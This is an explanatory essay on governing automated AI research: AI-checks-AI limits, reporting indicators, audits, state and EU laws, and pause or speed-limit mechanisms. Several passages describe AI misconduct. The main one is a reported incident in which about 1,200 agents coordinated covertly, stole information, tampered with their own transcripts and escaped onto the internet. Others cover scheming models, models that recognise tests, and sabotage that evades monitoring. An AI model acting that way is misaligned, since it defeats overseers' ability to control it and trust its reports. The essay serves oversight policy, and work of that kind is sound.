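A question about rights has no such statement to check. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. A court deciding whether police use of face recognition breaches it has to establish what the police do with the images, consider whether a less intrusive measure would work, and weigh the benefit against the intrusion. The facts may be in dispute, and no set of axioms defines "arbitrary".

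Officials can replace a right with something measurable and have a computer check that, but they still have to choose the measure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk about twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Statisticians then proved that an imperfect tool generally can't be fair in both senses if the groups reoffend at different rates. Calculating both measures exactly doesn't settle which one equal treatment requires.

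*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree. Governments could make some of their own work crisper, for example by requiring a formal proof that vote-counting software adds up the ballots correctly. But whether an election was free and whether an AI system is safe are both fuzzy questions.

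### AI systems that check other AI systems

If people can't keep up with an AI, they could ask another AI for help. Anthropic already does this with code, where human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide for software teams, similarly recommends that AI examine all changes while people judge whether each one does what they intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

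Catching a third of the bugs is useful, since skilled engineers had missed all of them, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds. Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, so the test shows Claude catching human mistakes. It provides much less evidence about whether Claude would notice the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

An AI that reviews code can be useful even if nobody fully trusts it, because an engineer can confirm a bug that it points out. But if it reports that the code is fine, the engineer must either believe it or read the code. Safety decisions depend heavily on this second kind of report, because a company that wants to release a model needs to know that nothing serious is wrong with it.

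Developers face the same difficulty when they use AI to do alignment research. In outline, people check today's model and then use it to gather evidence that the next model is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the next model helps assess its successor, and people do less of the work each time. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this process could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no model tried to sabotage the research.

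Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals. People are unreliable at this fuzzy task. Training an AI on human approval would teach it to satisfy the reviewers, so its remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones reviewers overlook. Copies of one model would also share many blind spots.

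Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 50% before anybody reads the papers. A model that isn't scheming would certainly pass each paper's test, and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, every model would pass every test. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

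In alignment research, a shared mistake might be discovered only after the company had begun using the unsafe model, whereas in physics later experiments usually expose such mistakes. One proposed remedy is to split a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the smaller questions would still be hard, and that existing methods don't properly combine answers whose errors are linked.

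AI can still do valuable safety research when success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce known faults such as deception and flattery. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. The benchmarks were chosen in advance, so nobody had to judge subjectively whether a method worked. That makes the result credible, but it means the study didn't test the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

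Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms" because building the AI that will do the research is itself alignment work. It would be the last alignment work that people did, and if they got it wrong, they would depend on the AI to discover the mistake. Conitzer welcomes some help from AI but wants people to stay involved, partly because leading models have recently failed in ways that nobody seems to have clearly anticipated.

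A better arrangement would use several AI systems that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Rost suggests having systems with different objectives check one another. Systems from rival developers would probably share fewer faults than copies of one model, although they learn from much of the same text. People would still need grounds for trusting at least one of the systems, and those grounds couldn't come from another AI. They could use the system's record on problems whose answers they already knew.

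### Better tools for parliaments, courts and citizens

Chan and colleagues want governments to buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. They also want citizens and civil society groups to get timely access to AI that can help detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. A parliamentary committee might use such a tool to check a million welfare decisions against the law. If it found 400 people who had lost their benefits despite meeting every condition, a court could review each case without trusting the tool.

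These tools would be less useful if the ministry, the parliament and the court all relied on the same model. A single fault could then mislead all three, and the model's developer would have influence over each. Parliaments and courts therefore need their own budgets and, where possible, different suppliers. Citizens' groups need timely access to new models because last year's model may be too weak to check a ministry's newest one. They also need records for the tools to examine, and AI companies may not want to share them. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has worked out how to use AI reliably for oversight, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

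Governments should also test the people who do the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval is useful for training AI only if someone audits it against independent measures of the quality of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also lists ways to evaluate oversight among the things effective oversight needs. Some airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and record how many the screeners catch. A regulator could test officials in the same way by adding known bad decisions to their queues. If an official caught only one in five, as Shaw and Nave's participants did, that official's approval of other decisions would be weak evidence that they were sound.

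*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that officials who must approve too many decisions one by one end up rubber-stamping them, and that nobody can approve every action an agent takes during a long task. It recommends matching the level of review to the stakes. People would approve individual decisions when the sums were large or the person affected was vulnerable. Otherwise, they would watch for unusual cases and review overall results.

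### Decisions that need a human reason

For the most serious decisions, such as imprisoning or deporting someone or taking away their income, the law could require an official to give a reason that the person can understand and challenge. That reason would have to justify the decision without relying on the AI's authority. For example, if an AI detected money laundering by a method nobody could follow, the prosecutor would still have to show the court the transfers.

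European law gives people some power to check automated decisions about them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the lender can't avoid the GDPR's limits on such decisions (Article 22) by having an employee sign the refusal. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of these decisions, and that a complex formula is not enough.

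A capable AI could find a plausible reason for almost any decision, and a busy official might simply adopt it. Even if every statement in it were true, the reason could mislead if the AI left out the facts on the other side. The rule would improve the paperwork but add little protection unless the person affected had a lawyer with an equally capable AI to find those facts, and time to use it.

The rule would also mean that governments sometimes have to reject a good decision because nobody can explain it. Rost notes that an AI limited to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth consulting. Rejecting unexplained decisions is easier to justify for imprisonment than for drug discovery, where trials can show that a medicine works even if nobody knows how the AI found it. Rost suggests limiting an AI's authority to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

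Such limits tend to erode. Rost expects legislatures to hand more areas to a system that has done well, with each step lawful and reasonable at the time. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because it had helped. Legislatures should therefore list early the decisions that require a human reason, and make the list hard to shorten.

The same principle could apply inside AI companies. Before a company let a model build its successor, a named person would have to explain why this was safe, in terms that outside experts could check. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, nobody may be able to give such an explanation for sufficiently capable models. Without one, the company would have to wait, and the rule would work only if somebody had the power to make it wait.

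## What would outsiders need to see inside AI companies?

Outsiders can't make a company wait if they don't know what it is about to do. Governments can test a model that is on sale, but if self-improvement began to accelerate, it would do so during internal deployment, before customers could use the model.

### Why rules about public release come too late

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to product law, which assumes that a product's danger begins when the company sells it. A carmaker can't hurt many people with a car it never sells, but an AI company can let an unreleased model rewrite its code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Internally, companies also often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request.

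Outsiders can learn about a released model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reporting, but they have almost no such evidence about a model that stays inside the company. Public test scores can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic acknowledges, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies.

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), officials wanted to understand the security risks before the models reached the market. Such tests could keep a dangerous model from the public, but the company may already have spent months using it to help develop its successor.

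Many researchers expect companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The group included 11 current or former employees of frontier developers and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would vary or gave other mixed answers.

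The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help rivals. Ten people mentioned that compute used to serve customers can't be used for research. Ten mentioned a reason to expect release, which is that companies need revenue and investors. These counts are rough because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and Claude sorted many of the answers into categories. The paper's abstract also gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for how many expected such models to be increasingly reserved for internal use. The reasons are more informative than the counts, and the compute argument would become stronger as AI research became more valuable.

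### Fourteen things a company could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how much AI research is done by AI systems, whether this speeds up progress, and whether human oversight keeps up. It also lists each indicator's weaknesses. A company that feared government intervention might understate its automation, and most of these weaknesses would make that easier.

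| What the company would report | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks, such as repeating a published experiment | Whether AI could take over the work | The company publishes only some results, or trains its models on the test |
| Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the work | It picks tasks that favour one side |
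| How often its monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Whether the monitoring works | It tries only the sabotage it knows how to spot |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating | How closely people need to watch the models | Models recognise the test and behave well |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | How fast software is improving | It chooses a test on which progress looks slow |
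| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Which teams gain most, for example safety or training | It asks a few people leading questions |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Whether people still steer the research | Staff play down the AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they do research or supervise AI | It counts a quick glance as a review |
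| Faults in AI-made work, by level of human review | How many mistakes get past people | It defines a fault narrowly |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Whether models act against their developer | It searches less hard, or calls the attempts misunderstandings |
| Number of researchers and how their performance varies | Whether fewer people do and oversee the work | It moves staff between job categories |
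| Compute used for training, experiments, research agents and customers | Whether the company is putting more AI to work on AI | It records the agents' work as experiments |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | It shifts costs between budgets |
| What AI may do without human approval | How far the company trusts AI to act alone | It allows exceptions that the list leaves out |

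Figures on staff, compute and spending look like the best place to start. Companies already keep them for payroll, planning and tax, so a false report would have to contradict other records. Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the company's survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

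Most of the indicators also measure automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important step. Suppose AI did nearly every research task at a company, but people still chose the direction and the other work had to wait for their decisions. Progress might then be only a little faster than before. If AI took over that last task, progress could speed up sharply while most of the indicators hardly changed. The list of permissions and the record of who made the major decisions would probably give the clearest warning.

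Outsiders need to see a company's figures as well as its conclusions, because experts can interpret the same figures very differently. Anthropic observed a productivity gain of about fourfold among its staff. It estimated that the gain would need to be roughly ten times larger, which implies about 40-fold, before AI progress as a whole doubled in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about fivefold would be enough. If that is right, Anthropic was already close to a threshold that it believed was far away.

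### What a worrying report would look like

Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers reported these invented figures six months apart:

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute running research agents | 10% | 30% |
| Share of compute serving customers | 50% | 35% |
| Time for the compute needed for a given score to halve | 8 months | 4 months |
| Changes AI makes to the company's code each week | 20,000 | 100,000 |
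| Hours people spend reviewing those changes each week | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Serious faults found after a change is in use | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

The company's software is now improving twice as fast. The company has also moved compute from paying customers to its own agents, presumably because it expects the research to be worth more than the lost sales. People are spending more hours on review, but the time they spend reviewing each change has fallen from 30 minutes to about seven. Serious faults have risen from 20 to 200 a week.

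Each row could have an innocent explanation. The company may have lost customers, a human researcher may have found a better training method, and the agents may have started splitting their work into smaller changes, though it would be odd for all three to happen at once. Still, the report would not prove that an intelligence explosion had begun, since the halving time might settle at four months. The case would be much stronger if the next report showed that it had fallen to two months. But that report would come three months later, and at the second report's pace, the software would by then be about 1.7 times as efficient.

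### Do the laws reach internal use?

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that partly cover AI companies' internal use of their systems. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
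|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Duties on internal use | A published safety framework that covers it, and confidential risk summaries every quarter | The same | Assessing and reducing serious risks throughout a model's life |
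| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California could fine a company with annual revenue of $50 billion at most $1 million for one violation. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion.

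California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. A company could therefore treat months of work by thousands of agents as an experiment rather than extensive use. The quarterly summaries the laws require don't have to include the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to check them. California also lets a company propose another reasonable schedule for them.

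Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose, and it could judge each one too small.

Incident reports have a different weakness, because companies only have to report what the law defines as an incident. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the Hugging Face break-in, according to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated over a makeshift message board, stole private information and tried to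 tamper with their own transcripts. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that California's law did not require a report.

EU law is broader in some ways. It covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper also think its exemption for scientific research should not cover work on a commercial model, although the boundaries are untested. But the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the company puts the model on the market. Until then, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

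Regulators also have to know what to ask for. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and models, but the department could make little use of that power if it didn't know a model existed. New York partly solves this by making large developers register and renew every two years, though the register identifies only the companies and not the models they run.

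Illinois's SB 315, a law similar to California's and New York's, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could provide the checking that the other two states lack, if auditors can examine unreleased models. But the first audits are more than a year away, a long time given how quickly Claude has been taking over Anthropic's research.

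### The White House accord

A voluntary agreement could bring in auditors sooner. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that by the end of the year each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January.

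The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and Faisal found no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could end the arrangement without breaking any law. Still, the accord covers six companies and would start at least a year before the audits in Illinois. It would help most if legislators used the first audits to learn what to require by law.

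### What an auditor could check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company, because a favourable report on one product can be accurate and still mislead. For example, an auditor might find that a public chatbot is well controlled but never learn that an internal version has fewer safeguards and permission to change the company's code. The auditor therefore needs to know which models exist, what the company uses its compute for and who approves the important decisions.

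Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system and reading a limited set of documents. The second takes months and adds compute records, internal safety documents and interviews with staff. The third lasts years and gives the auditor full access to the models and the right to look into any concern. The highest is continuous and would catch a company that was trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level for all frontier developers and the second for the leading ones. The upper two are not yet feasible.

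This is a serious limit, because audits at the lower levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. They can still be useful. For example, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, which gave outsiders an opinion from a reviewer that had read the redacted parts. But METR saw the full report only because Anthropic chose to share it.

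Auditors could also test whether staff understand their company's research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads covers work that people supervise and approve, whether or not they understand it.

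Such an audit would expose people who approve work they haven't read, and it would be hard to prepare for if the auditor chose the topic. But it would not require staff to explain a model's behavior any better than the industry generally can. A team could pass by explaining exactly how it trained a model, without knowing whether the model was safe.

### Inspectors and employees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest national banks. Chan and colleagues suggest similarly embedding outside auditors or supervisors in the AI companies whose models are most capable at AI research.

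Inspectors would notice changes between reports, such as a team that had stopped reviewing its agents' code. But they would need new methods. Bodkin and colleagues point out that when American bank supervisors revised their guidance on the risks of banks' mathematical models in 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing quickly. Inspectors also need to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors.

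Employees can report things that a company hides from its inspectors. California protects staff who report a serious danger if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role might notice a problem first and have no protection under this provision. Large developers in California must also have an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates on any investigation. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

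Companies can put strong pressure on staff to keep quiet. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes speaking out less risky, but it helps only if someone notices the wrongdoing. If a few dozen people supervised research by a million agents, no human would see most of the wrongdoing.

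These methods work best together. If a company secretly trained a model and left it out of its quarterly report, the regulator would see nothing unusual. An auditor comparing the report with the compute records might find a gap months later, and an inspector might notice within days that a data centre was unusually busy. Only an employee would be likely to know that a manager had ordered staff to leave the model out.

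### Secrecy, cost and independence

AI companies have legitimate secrets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate how a company divides its compute as highly sensitive, because it would reveal how much compute the company has compared with its competitors and how productive its research is. They suggest that governments collect some figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals protect the companies, but they can hide a large change at one of them. If one of five equally large companies raised its agents' share of compute from 10% to 50% while the others stayed at 10%, the industry average would rise only to 18%, so the regulator, at least, needs figures for each company.

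Every auditor is one more person whom a spy could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. They propose that auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, that only part of the audit team see it, and that AI tools summarise what is too sensitive to share. An audit could also improve security by finding weaknesses in the systems that store the models. The risk of theft justifies limiting what information leaves the premises, but it is a poor reason to keep auditors out.

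Cost is a weaker objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious, because AI companies compete for the same experts. Brundage and colleagues worry that if the number of auditors grows too quickly, auditing could become box-ticking.

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, and other ways to pay auditors. Funding audits through a levy on all frontier developers,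 and having a regulator choose each auditor, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But a government could then choose auditors who would harass a company it disliked, so the regulator would also need to be independent of the government.

If an audit takes six months, the company may have replaced its models several times before the audit is finished. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings expire when the facts behind them change, and that automated monitoring cover the parts that change fastest. During an intelligence explosion, findings might expire almost as soon as the auditor wrote them. Continuous access to a few reliable records, especially of compute use, would then be more useful than a thorough annual report.

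### Transparency or red lines?

The researchers in the interview study disagreed about red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One former employee of a frontier developer called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Some researchers doubted that anyone could write a useful one. A ban on "self-improvement" is too vague to enforce, while a limit based on a particular test score is easy to measure but may have little to do with the danger. Others thought that compliance would be very hard to verify, or that a red line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late.

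Almost all of the 25 interviewees favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often before the interviewer had asked. They mainly wanted mandatory reports on the automation of AI research, more visibility into internal models and continued human oversight. Seven worked at frontier developers at the time, and reporting rules would restrict their employers less than a ban. Most interviewees still took the danger seriously. Field and colleagues count 20 who named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, though Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 from a chart in the same study.

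Transparency is easier to agree on than limits because it commits nobody to a response. It is a good first step, since reports would help governments set better limits later. But a regulator could receive accurate figures every week and still fail to prevent a company from losing control of its models. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much of their research is done by AI, but that neither has proposed a level at which it would slow down.

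## Who could order a company to slow down or stop?

The only people known to have delayed a frontier developer's training are its own managers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold that summer while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the company would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late. Both companies chose to wait, and almost nobody outside them could have made them.

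### Who has the power today

A company's board can, within a day, order a training run stopped or dismiss a chief executive who refuses to stop it. But its legal power may not be enough to make a decision last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Since 2025, under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, a safety committee of OpenAI's board has been able to halt a model's release even if the company's own rules allow the release. This power does not clearly cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

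No American regulator can stop a training run just because it is dangerous. California and New York can fine a company, but neither state's AI law lets an official halt its work. Nuclear regulators have much more power. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The commission could do this because a reactor needs a licence, which a training run does not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory rules for the AI industry, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

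A legislature could create such a regulator or ban the work outright, and it can act quickly in a visible crisis. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank on doubtful legal authority, and three days later Congress passed a law approving the closure in a single day. The public could see the queues outside the banks then, but an intelligence explosion might begin without any visible sign.

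Judges can issue a temporary order within hours, but only if somebody brings a case the court will hear. In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider started up that September, before the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In 2010 an appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm gave the men no right to sue. Somebody with much better evidence about AI could still fail for the same reason.

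The operator of a data centre could act fastest, by stopping the computers within minutes, but it has the least legal reason to act. Its contracts may let it suspend a customer for a security breach, but probably not for building a worrying model. Operators often can't tell what a customer's chips are computing, and they may not want to interfere, because they often have a financial interest in the work. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. Google also runs its own models in its own data centres.

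### Six kinds of limit

A stop order is the most drastic option. Ord and Chan et al. list milder ones, including speed limits and pauses when an AI reaches a set level of ability. Each needs a trigger, someone to measure whether it has been met, and a rule for when work may resume.

| Limit | What triggers it | Who measures | What lifts it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions before each scale-up | Plans for a larger training run or wider internal use | The company, then an auditor or regulator | Proof that the safeguards work | The reviewer accepts weak evidence |
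| Cap on gains in a given period | Progress above the permitted rate | The company, with an auditor repeating its tests | Time | The measure misses some kinds of progress |
| Pause at a capability threshold | A model reaches a stated level of ability | Testers, ideally from outside | Safeguards that match the ability | Tests come too late, or the company moves the threshold |
| Isolation | AI systems start doing risky research | Security staff who try to break out | The work ends, or a review finds it safe | The AI finds a gap, or people carry its results out |
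| Halt to particular workloads | An alarm or incident | Monitoring software and the data centre's operator | Staff rule out a threat or fix the fault | The company moves the work elsewhere |
| Ban | Any work on the forbidden system | A regulator and the courts | New legislation | The definition is vague, or the work moves abroad |

OpenAI has tried several of these on itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Its new monitoring system pages staff when a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it makes a pause the default, whereas most rules let work continue until somebody proves it is dangerous.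 OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers.

AI systems are hard to isolate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got onto the internet without permission. Chan and colleagues suggest using "air-gapped" networks, which have no outside connection, for some of this work. These networks would make escape much harder, but they would not slow self-improvement, because an isolated system could still design its successor.

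Pauses work best when they start automatically, so that nobody has to decide in the moment. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. But a share index is a public number that updates every second, while testers have to estimate an AI model's ability, often using tests that the company designed.

### How a speed limit might work

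A speed limit also needs a number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, provides one by multiplying the growth in training compute by the growth in software efficiency. If compute and efficiency each triple in a year, the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3, or ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and the scaleup would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

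Suppose a regulator capped growth at the ninefold annual pace, which allows a factor of about 1.73 each quarter, since four such quarters multiply to nine. In one quarter, a company adds 30% more compute, and its AI agents find a way to train equally good models with half as much compute. The combined scale-up is 1.3 × 2, or 2.6, which should take about 5.2 months under the cap. The company has used only three, so it would have to wait a little over two more months before building on the new method.

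An auditor could check the compute figure against the data centre's records. To check the efficiency figure, the auditor could train small models with the old and new methods and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same score. However, a method that works on small models might do better or worse on large ones. The cap would not cover gains that neither figure includes, such as better tools or more time for a model to think before answering. If a company stored up discoveries while it waited, it could use them all at once when the cap was lifted.

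Landymore reports that Amodei has announced a simpler speed limit, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. This guarantees a minimum generation time, so at most 26 rounds of self-improvement fit into a year. The limit is easy to check from a log of dates, but it doesn't restrict how much better each model can be than the last. Anthropic could also shorten the wait whenever it liked.

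Altman wants to limit how capable AI becomes instead of how fast it advances. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on such limits and put safeguards in place before each increase. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. The principle makes sense, but a regulator couldn't enforce it until somebody worked out how to measure the gap in ability between a superintelligence and a person.

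### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with a threshold for automated AI research. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 version, OpenAI's revised 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI makes progress much faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast, or could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
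| Promised response | More security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and a published risk report | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety councils |
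| What has changed | Dropped its promise to pause and an earlier threshold | Said in 2025 that it might relax its rules if a rival released a similarly risky model | Added internal use to its reviews in 2025, but made its measures depend partly on what rivals do |

Only OpenAI promises to stop at this threshold. Anthropic used to make a similar promise. It also had an earlier threshold, at which AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and the company would have to make the case that it had dealt with the risks. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this earlier threshold, but said this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy, dropping both the earlier threshold and the promise to pause.

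Anthropic had planned the change for some time, although the timing looks bad. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for it for about a year. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In fact, the old policy had an escape clause in case rivals didn't take similar precautions. An Anthropic executive argued that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

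In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund started out critical of the policy change but came to view it more favourably. A threshold that triggers a costly pause gives a company a reason to deny having reached it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a risk is high and explain why it is going ahead. That honesty is valuable if a regulator or a court can act on the admission, but at the moment neither can do much with it.

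In July, Anthropic again narrowed its definition of doubling the pace of progress. It would not count a case where AI was doing most of the research but progress was no faster than before because new ideas had become harder to find. This is reasonable for detecting an explosion in progress. But people might already have lost control of the research, and the policy's other test would not be met until AI could replace the whole research staff.

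*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold comes too late and that the company itself judges whether it has been crossed. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for three months before OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, the company would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The paper suggests drawing the line where AI can do the work behind a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which takes a good researcher about two months. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

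The company made the same promise to halt if a model reaches Critical, the framework's highest level, in computer security, and it has already had to apply that promise. On August 7, it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level.

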